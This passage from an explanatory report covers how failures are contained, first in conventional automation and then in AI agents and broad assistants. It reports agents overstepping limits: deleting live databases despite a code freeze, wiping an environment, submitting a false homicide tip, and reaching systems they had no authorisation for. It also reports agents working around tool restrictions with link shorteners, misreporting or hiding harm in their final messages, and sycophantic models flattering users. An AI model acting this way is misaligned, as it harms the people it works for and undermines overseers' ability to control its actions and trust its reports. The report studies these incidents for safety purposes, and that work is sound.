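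Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what a safe system had to do, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

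*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that work for different people but share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The coordinator got better results in all four settings. In one, which resembled code maintenance, four users each wanted a repair added to a shared program before a deadline that didn't leave time for all of them. Teams of Claude agents achieved about 80% of the best possible value and the coordinator about 92%, mainly because the teams didn't put the most valuable repairs first.

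These results measure how well the group performed, not how safe it was, but one of the remedies is relevant to oversight. In the shared orders, an agent often checked out before reading a message about what another user needed. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs without changes, 46% succeeded with Claude Opus 5 and 30% with Claude Sonnet 5. Allowing only a lead agent to check out did no better. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the figures rose to 73% and 62%.

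A warehouse with separate agents for rosters, routes and purchasing could use a fixed rule of this kind, such as one that blocks route changes until the routing agent has loaded the latest roster. It would also need to give one person or agent the job of testing the combined plan and the authority to change any part of it.

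## Accidents in conventional automation

If nobody catches a mistake in time, a developer that first deployed its AI system on a narrow task has to hope the damage stays within that task. Conventional software is a good test of whether it would. A trading program or a crew-scheduling tool has one job and no general intelligence, so if a narrow task were enough to contain a failure, these programs' failures would do little harm outside that job.

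*Containment* can be broken down into four measures:

- **Speed:** how much harm the system can do before someone stops it.
- **Reach:** how many people and organisations the failure affects.
- **Coupling:** how many other systems stop working properly as a result.
- **Reversibility:** how much of the harm anyone can undo, and at what cost.

A bad roster for one warehouse usually does little harm, because the manager has days to notice it, it affects a few dozen people, little else depends on it, and a corrected version can replace it. Errors in some other narrow jobs are much worse on these four measures.

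### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might go out in ten pieces, and the program was supposed to stop once it had bought all 1,000.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested the feature. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch for turning Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the installation, and Knight did not require a second person to check. On that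 server the switch still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began. The program then made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Engineers looked for the fault as the trading continued, and in the process removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This started the old feature on those servers too.

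Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the program ran. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

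Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Staff had to notice the problem on a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight needed a permission enforced by software, but the limit worked only as an instruction to staff. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems traded on leftover test data. It had fixed that system without asking whether the others needed better controls. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

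### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other companies. Programs find these services through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. One AWS database service, DynamoDB, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and the software that keeps them up to date has a very narrow job.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how that software deleted the addresses it was maintaining. One program regularly drew up a new plan, which listed the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but only once, before it started. Late on 19 October this happened:

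1. One Enactor ran unusually slowly while it was applying a plan.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete very old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database's main entry point in the region.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. They identified the source after 50 minutes and restored the records within about two hours and 40 minutes.

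The disruption continued because other AWS services relied on the database. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them and tried to re-register them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. A backlog of network settings then caused working machines to fail their health checks, and another automatic system took some of them out of service. The event lasted about 14 and a half hours, roughly five times as long as the original database fault.

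Companies that used Amazon's call-centre service couldn't answer some customer calls, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. The outage was partly contained. Rented computers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could use those copies. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Conventional software caused this outage, but an AWS incident that December involved the company's Kiro coding agent.

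### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Software can also fail slowly. Between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023). The order covers how the airline treated those passengers. The department closed a related inquiry into unrealistic flight schedules without reaching a finding. The best accounts of the crew-scheduling breakdown therefore come from two interested parties, the airline and its pilots' union, which both testified at a Senate hearing in February 2023.

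Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, gave the airline's account in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). A winter storm stopped nearly all of Southwest's flights in Denver and at Chicago's Midway airport, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights, so a crew that couldn't leave Denver on Thursday left other flights uncovered on Friday and Saturday. Staff normally cancel flights in batches well before a storm, but this time they cancelled many at the last minute, and schedulers couldn't record the changes fast enough. The software kept running, but it couldn't assign crews to new flights without current information about them.

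Casey Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that Southwest used one program to rearrange aircraft and another to rearrange crews, and that their plans could contradict each other. By Murray's count, the airline flew 517 empty planes to get aircraft and crews back together, many of them on routes where it had cancelled passenger flights. Southwest recovered only after it cut its schedule by two-thirds for three days.

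The two accounts largely agree about the mechanism but differ over blame. Watterson stressed the severity of the storm. Murray pointed out that other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble, and that thunderstorms in Florida had caused a similar breakdown at Southwest in October 2021. This suggests the fault lay mostly in how Southwest used the program and what it had connected it to.

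An even simpler piece of software, Southwest's website for refund requests, added to the harm. It asked for a first name, a last name and a six-character booking code. If a customer typed a zero instead of the letter O, the site treated the request as invalid but showed no error message, and it hadn't collected any contact details. Thousands of people believed their refunds were on the way when nobody was processing them. Southwest paid them after the department's auditors found the problem. Although it couldn't make up for missed Christmases, Southwest paid passengers more than $600 million overall in refunds and expenses.

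### Warehouse speed targets

Automation can hurt people without malfunctioning. Amazon tracks how quickly its warehouse staff work and has disciplined people who missed its speed requirements. Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations* describes what a Senate committee learned from company documents about Project Soteria, a 2020 internal study of two temporary pandemic policies: more time off and a pause in disciplining workers over speed. The study found that both policies lowered the risk of injury, and it recommended keeping them. Amazon's leaders declined because keeping them might reduce productivity.

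A second internal study estimated that people who pick items from shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of lower-back injury rose. That is about one every 19 seconds, assuming no breaks. According to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, workers told the committee they regularly exceeded this number, and the report concluded that Amazon never set rules to prevent it.

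Amazon rejects the committee's report and accuses its chair, Senator Bernie Sanders, of misleading the public. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* adds that Amazon called the second study's proposed remedy "ineffective". Still, the evidence is stronger than in most such disputes because much of it comes from the company's own researchers. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reports that regulators in Washington state also found a link between speed and injuries. The tracking software's share of the harm is harder to determine, since managers chose the targets. But software that counts every item, even when it works correctly, makes a harsh target much easier to enforce.

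### Cooling control, widened in steps

Cooling a data centre is another narrow job with a lot at stake, because servers that overheat can take down everything that runs on them. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind automated cooling in stages. In 2016 they built a system that recommended settings, which operators checked and applied themselves. The operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations but found that applying them took too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next stage, in which the system applied its settings directly.

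Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible settings and discarded any settings whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence. It checked the rest against the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against separate limits. If the AI broke a limit, the controls switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the older fixed rules at any time. Google also kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than might have saved the most energy, and planned to widen it later.

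Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below after nine months. The developers reported these figures themselves, and a comparison with the past can include the effects of other changes.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment with a fairer comparison. A similar system cooled buildings on a university campus and a commercial complex that included a clinic. One method was to alternate days between the AI and the existing rule-based controller, so that both ran in similar weather. The AI saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

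Their paper also shows what the limits could and couldn't guarantee. Software could always keep a setting, such as a target water temperature, within a fixed range. It couldn't guarantee a future sensor reading, because that also depended on the weather and on how many people were in the building. The researchers therefore trained several neural networks to predict each reading and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For a reading with an upper limit, the controller considered only settings for which

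predicted reading + α × uncertainty ≤ limit,

where α sets how cautious the controller is. This makes a violation less likely, but it relies on the predictions being roughly right, and the researchers sometimes had to adjust the system by hand.

The task hardly changed across these stages, but the system's permissions grew from making suggestions to acting within tight limits. This is decent evidence that a developer can widen permissions gradually, though it comes from a few sites and from companies describing their own work. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that algorithms are still further along than the evidence from real deployments.

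### Narrow tasks with high stakes

| | Speed | Reach | Coupling | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knight Capital** | $460 million lost in 45 minutes | Knight and investors in the same stocks | Direct connection to the exchanges | Knight could unwind the trades only at a loss |
| **AWS** | Lookups failed at once | Customers of one region, and their own users | Very high | Records in under three hours, most services within a day |
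| **Southwest** | Several days | Over two million passengers | Aircraft, crews, hotels and phone lines | Refunds, but not missed holidays |
| **Amazon warehouses** | Builds up over many shifts | Warehouse workers | Low | Some injuries last |
| **Cooling control** | New settings every five minutes | Users of the servers, if cooling failed | High | Operators can return to fixed rules |

All these tasks are narrow, but none is low-stakes. Narrowness limits the kinds of harm a system can do more than it limits the amount. Knight's program could only trade, so it could never have leaked medical records or given bad medical advice, but its trades nearly destroyed the company.

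The three breakdowns aren't a fair sample, because officials and companies rarely write long reports about failures that hurt nobody. A developer can't use them to estimate how often narrow software fails, but they do show that a narrow task isn't enough to contain a failure. The fourth premise holds when the system acts slowly enough for someone to intervene, when few other systems depend on it, and when people can undo its actions. A developer has to check those conditions for each job.

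### What a more capable system would have changed

Knight could have prevented the disaster with much simpler safeguards than a frontier model. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a second check of the installation could have averted it, and a program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have detected the fault almost immediately. A frontier model reading Knight's emails might well have connected 97 messages about an abandoned feature with the newly installed code. But an agent with permission to change the code during trading could also have made the engineers' mistake faster, by removing the new code from the working servers.

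At AWS, a capable model might have found the timing fault in the code before it caused an outage, which is probably the biggest benefit AI could offer in a case like this. It might also have diagnosed the outage in less than 50 minutes. Whether it would have helped with recovery is more doubtful. The engineers had no procedure for the overloaded server manager and worked cautiously to avoid making things worse, and a fast agent might not have been so careful. The outage also disabled some of AWS's internal tools, so a repair agent that relied on the same database would have failed too.

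Southwest would probably have gained the most. The airline later spent $112.4 million on its control centre, partly on better software for getting aircraft and crews back into position. By September 2025 it ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. In *Order 2025-12-4* (2025), the Department of Transportation credits the investment, although weather and the performance of other airlines also affect a ranking. But a better planner would have needed to know where the crews were. With the records Southwest had that week, it might have assigned flights to pilots who were stuck somewhere else. An agent that could also contact the crews and update the records would have been more useful, but it would have needed wider permissions.

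A more capable system wouldn't have helped Amazon's warehouse workers much, because the company already had the research on injuries and declined to act on it. A system better at raising output per hour might have pushed the workers harder.

The comparison with AI agents has limits. Knight's program repeated one error until people stopped it, and an automatic limit that cut off its access to the exchanges would have stopped it too. A capable agent might look for another way in, since agents in tests have searched for ways around obstacles to a goal. A limit on a share-trading agent would therefore have to be somewhere the agent can't change it, such as in the exchange's own systems.

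## Incidents with AI agents doing operational work

An AI agent that can look for ways around a limit might also notice a danger that Knight's trading program would have missed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gathered public reports of 253 incidents with agents and rebuilt many of them as experiments. The results of this project, called ROGUE-AI, suggest that containing agents depends on much the same conditions as containing older software.

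### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent then ran commands that deleted the company's live production database. Nobody had attacked or tricked the agent, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's message that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent also misreported some of what it had done.

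The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete live data. ROGUE-AI traces the loss to the use of one database for both the agent's development work and the live site. With separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed only test data.

In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a small application. A file in the project mentions that the test and live versions share a database, and the automated tests start by erasing and recreating one of its tables. An agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. In a comparison version, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

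The rate depends heavily on the details. When the researchers repeated the code-freeze case 60 times with GPT-5.6-luna, the model deleted nothing. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code stopped and asked for permission when run as customers would use them but with approval prompts switched off.

### DataTalks.Club

The coder Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS when the agent deleted years of course data from a different site, DataTalks.Club. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes everything in that record. Claude Code ran the command with an old state file, which removed the servers and database of the live DataTalks.Club site.

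Wang, Alam and colleagues classify this as a "wrong target" incident, in which the agent took a legitimate kind of action on the wrong thing. Unlike the Replit agent, it had no standing instruction against making changes. The task was narrow, but the agent also had access to an unrelated project, and it did the damage with a single command.

When researchers rebuilt this case, neither Codex nor Claude Code repeated the deletion in three sessions each. The researchers suspect that public reports leave out too much of the conversation and tool outputs before the command. It is clear what the agent did, but the experiments don't confirm why.

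### Two accounts of an AWS interruption

In December 2025, two months after the DNS failure, AWS had the much smaller interruption that involved its Kiro agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the *Financial Times*' account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

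Amazon blames user error, saying a misconfigured role gave too much access. It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although according to The Decoder it had said only that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing service.

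The two accounts agree that someone's permissions were too broad. They also agree on the remedy, since Amazon now requires a second person to review production access, the check that the newspaper's sources said was missing. They disagree about whether the agent's involvement matters. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but it is harder to say whether a person would have, because deleting everything is a drastic way to make a change. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures in its statement.

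If the 13-hour figure is right, this interruption lasted nearly as long as the one in October. It did far less harm because hardly anything else depends on a cost report. That did not make Kiro's task or permissions any safer, and the same action on the DynamoDB records could have been disastrous.

### Anthropic's tests on real websites

The agent in the AWS case was working on the system it was supposed to change, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models affected organisations that had no part in the work. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to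 US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

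A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control stopped the tip before it reached the police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did no damage, but the department's complaint is reasonable, because a false tip that reached a detective could have wasted days or pointed at an innocent person.

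According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit this description well, because nothing was blocking the model. The list of forbidden actions had left this one out. A tool that could read pages but not submit anything would have prevented the tip even if nobody had thought of police forms. Such a tool needs careful design, though, because the link-shortening cases show that checking only a web address doesn't reveal where a shortened link leads.

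Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches this kind of behaviour. It considers these cases much less serious than some it disclosed earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July, some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. The same month, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

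| | Task | Access beyond the task | Missing check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replit** | Build an application | The live database | The freeze existed only as an instruction | Agent deleted live records |
| **DataTalks.Club** | Move another site | The whole live site | The agent carried out its own plan | Years of course data lost, then recovered |
| **AWS Cost Explorer** | Change one system | Broader permissions than Amazon expected | A second person's approval | One service down in one region |
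| **Philadelphia police site** | Try tasks on random web pages | Forms on any live website | Nothing limited form submissions | False tip, which went to spam |

### What 199 incidents have in common

Four cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each one against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 244 but had to correct details in 76 of those, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Two reports conflicted with their own sources. One of them blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's investigation had found human error.

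The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Coding agents account for 67 of them, AI developers' own tests for 30, add-on tools and packages for 28, and company assistants and web-browsing agents for 17 each. The rest involve personal assistants (15), payments and trading (10), groups of agents (8), customer service (5) and cloud operations (2).

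Many of the 199 are demonstrations, in which a security researcher shows that an attack would work on a real product. Only 72 caused harm in ordinary use, and their causes are very different:

| Main cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrusted instruction:** the agent followed text that someone had planted in a web page, email or document | 82 | 2 |
| **Unchecked authority:** it took a high-impact step that a person would have needed approval for | 27 | 21 |
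| **Goal overreach:** it left the scope of its task | 27 | 10 |
| **Wrong target:** it acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| **Instruction disregard:** it broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 8 | 7 |
| **Other causes** | 30 | 9 |

In 62 of the 72 incidents, there was no attacker. The agent was doing its job and ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a live database, a long inbox or a payment amount in the wrong unit. Planted instructions, known as prompt injection, caused only two of the incidents, although they are what security researchers mostly study. The most common result was lost data, in 32 cases.

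These incidents count against the idea that giving an AI a narrow job limits the damage it can do. An agent that tidies folders or fixes bugs can cause harm even when no member of the public is trying to misuse it. But companies can prevent much of this harm themselves, since they control what their agents can access.

### The missing denominator

It would be easy to conclude from these counts that coding is the most dangerous job for an agent. But coding agents lead the list partly because people use them so much. A failure rate needs a denominator:

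failure rate = incidents ÷ tasks attempted.

Nobody has published the number of tasks attempted in each setting. Suppose, for illustration, that coding agents attempted 10 million tasks and customer service agents attempted 200,000. The 67 coding incidents would amount to 6.7 per million tasks, and the five customer service incidents to 25 per million. Customer service would have fewer incidents but almost four times the rate. Different assumptions could just as easily reverse this result.

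The same problem affects comparisons over time. ROGUE-AI found 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but companies also gave them more work and journalists paid more attention to them.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 records from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI system took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered damage. They warn readers not to treat that share as the risk of deploying an agent, because it mostly reflects who publishes. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. People also seldom report cases where a safeguard worked.

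Their figures on autonomy show how such a catalogue can mislead. Realized harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems, but in only 8% of those about systems that need a person's approval. This difference is weak evidence that approval prevents accidents, because 23 of the 25 records about systems that need approval are researchers' demonstrations or disclosures of security flaws, which almost never involve realized harm.

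The finding that most harm involves no attacker also depends on which incidents a catalogue includes. In the registry, 34 of the 81 cases of realized harm (42%) were failures without an adversary, compared with 86% of the 72 in ROGUE-AI. Part of the difference probably arises because Wang, Alam and colleagues left out agents whose own operators meant harm and counted attack campaigns separately. The 86% figure is more useful to a company that wants an agent for its own work, but it isn't a fixed rate. Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

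Neither catalogue can settle whether narrow deployments are safer than broad ones. Both sort incidents by setting and cause, which doesn't separate narrow deployments from broad ones, since a coding agent may have one small task or the freedom to act across a whole company. ROGUE-AI also counts only harm from actions that an agent took through a tool, so it would leave out a case where a broad assistant gave someone dangerous medical advice.

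The third large collection, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, covers what the people involved could do about a failure. It sorts 695 incidents, some of them with chatbots, into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. The two settings differed in what people could know, see, stop and undo, which depended heavily on how the company had set up the system. For example, customers who lost access to Cost Explorer had never used Kiro and couldn't have stopped it. This collection has no denominator either, so it shows what form failures take but not how often they happen. The researchers also checked a sample of 280 reports that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, so the count is incomplete even for the databases they used.

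### Rebuilding the incidents

An experiment can provide the comparison that a list of accidents lacks. ROGUE-AI treats each report as a claim that a particular *hazard*, such as a shared database, led an agent to cause harm. The researchers built two offline copies of each situation, using AI agents for much of the work. One copy contains the hazard, and the other, the matched control, has the same task without it. They ran agents on both copies, then used ordinary software to check the files, records or payments for harm.

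The study did not rely on the agents' own reports, which could be incomplete or false. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, so a manager who read only that message would have missed more than half of the accidents.

For a given model, the effect of a hazard is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where *h* is the harm, *H* is the hazard, and ¬*H* means that the hazard is absent. The word "do" marks that the researchers set the hazard themselves. That matters because companies that share databases may also be careless in other ways, and a simple comparison between companies would mix those effects together.

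GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of its 357 sessions with a hazard, or 17.9%. In the controls it caused harm in 1 of 549, or 0.2%. The estimated effect is therefore

64/357 − 1/549 ≈ 0.177,

or about 17.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the harm came from the hazards, and hardly any from the tasks themselves.

The researchers made 108 of these rebuilds, covering 96 incidents, and ran five models on each. With the hazard present, harm occurred in 18% of sessions for GPT-5.6-luna, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% for GPT-5.6-sol, 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. No model exceeded 1% in the controls. The higher rates come only from sessions containing a hazard that had already led to an incident with an agent, so they aren't the odds that an agent will cause harm on an ordinary day.

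Wang, Alam and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the rebuilds, which overstates the strength of the evidence. In the main runs, only 32 of the 108 rebuilds showed a statistically significant effect. Another 23 produced some harm without reaching significance, and 51 produced none. The researchers later produced harm in 39 of those 51, 23 by using older or weaker models and 16 by revising the rebuild, for example by giving the agent more turns. The comparison with the controls is convincing, but the five main models made many of the reported mistakes rarely or not at all.

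Newer models may also do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models. The researchers didn't test GPT-6 Astra.

Still, the choice of model mattered much less than the situation. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models explained 2%. Every model caused harm in 18 rebuilds, including one that involved tidying documents. Some cloud storage services leave an empty placeholder on a computer for each file moved online. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, which destroyed the files. Codex and Claude Code both did this in every session, but caused no harm in the other nine cases of destructive actions the researchers tried with them.

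### Safer settings and timely warnings

The same bug fix can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the agent's work shares data with the live service, whether its permissions reach beyond the job, and whether someone must confirm steps that are hard to undo. Separating the data removed almost all the danger in the Replit rebuild, and limiting permissions and requiring confirmation also made a large difference.

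In cases of unchecked authority, the five models caused harm in 29% to 44% of sessions. Checks on their tools, such as spending caps and restricted login details, reduced this to between 2% and 5% in the rebuilds that used them. But some checks were easy to evade. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action, harm returned in 10% to 43% of sessions, depending on the model. For example, one check blocked a list of web addresses, but an agent fetched the same kind of data from an unlisted address. A fixed rule protects best when it limits what the agent can do, whatever form the request takes.

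An agent can also lose an instruction but keep the permissions that the instruction was meant to limit. In one of the catalogued incidents, a user had told an email assistant only to suggest deletions. The assistant later condensed its working text to save space, lost the instruction and deleted more than 200 emails.

Requiring confirmation worked best, with no harm in 135 sessions across the five models. But the person confirming was a simulated user who approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired or distracted, so real reviewers would do worse. The extra step can also reduce the share of tasks a model finishes. GPT-5.6-luna finished 26% with confirmation and 40% without any defence, though the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation. A company could limit this loss by requiring confirmation only for deletions, payments and other steps that it can't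 easily reverse.

The researchers also tried warning the agent. They took the rebuilds each model had failed most often and changed one thing at a time. The note in the last row named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the live database.

| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| **None** | 85% to 98% |
| **Irrelevant note after each tool output** | 83% to 98% |
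| **User's rule repeated** | 67% to 80% |
| **Note that states the fact but not its consequence** | 58% to 82% |
| **Safe method available, but not mentioned in the task** | 67% to 100% |
| **Safe method named in the task** | 17% to 60% |
| **Note that states the hazard and its consequence** | 2% to 62% |

With the full warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one of 40 sessions. The warning helped the other models less, but for each of them it did better than an irrelevant note of the same length. Repeating the rule achieved little, probably because the agents hadn't recognised that they were about to break it. Another model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already received output that showed the hazard but never mentioned it before acting.

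Such warnings are limited because somebody has to know about the hazard to write them. An engineer who could write "these tests erase the live database" could also move the tests to another database, which would be the better fix. Warnings seem most useful where software can detect a type of danger without information about the particular case, such as a command aimed at a live system or a suspiciously empty file.

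Warnings also can't replace limits on what an agent is able to do. When researchers replayed the harmful steps one at a time and showed the model a warning each time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still took the step in 22 of 49 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15 of 49.

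## Harms from broad assistants

When an agent wipes a database, its owner usually finds out soon afterwards, but harm from a broad assistant can be harder to notice. It can happen in a conversation that nobody else reads, and the person harmed may be pleased with the answer. Catalogues of agent incidents mostly leave out this kind of harm.

Broad assistants add several risks. People bring them requests that the developer never planned for. Some users are very young, ill or in a crisis, and others want to hurt someone. A model's tendencies also affect everyone who uses it. A financial adviser who tells clients what they want to hear might mislead a few hundred people, but more than a billion people use AI. If a tendency seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 10,000 of a billion users, but a trial with 1,000 testers would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone it harmed.

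Some people in despair also use narrow products that are open to the public. But one who contacts a shoe shop's AI refund agent will probably talk about shoes, and the shop can send any other conversation to its staff.

### User approval as a proxy

Developers of broad assistants often score answers by user approval. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind users prefer. If people rate agreeable answers slightly higher than accurate ones, the training will make the model more agreeable. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It closely resembles the specification gaming in the dispatch example, except that customers supply the flawed score.

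*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 leading models. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did across the whole study.

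They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical version of an AI model. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This shows that people can prefer an assistant that gives them worse advice. However, the experiment only measured what people said just after one conversation, so it doesn't establish what happened to their relationships afterwards.

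More flattery doesn't always bring more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be accurate, mildly flattering or very flattering, and compared these versions with the ordinary model. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the very flattering one 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary model.

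People may dislike bluntness more than they like praise, or the ordinary model may already have been about as flattering as users wanted. With about 50 people for each version in each study, the studies could also have missed modest differences. In any case, a developer that chose among these four versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

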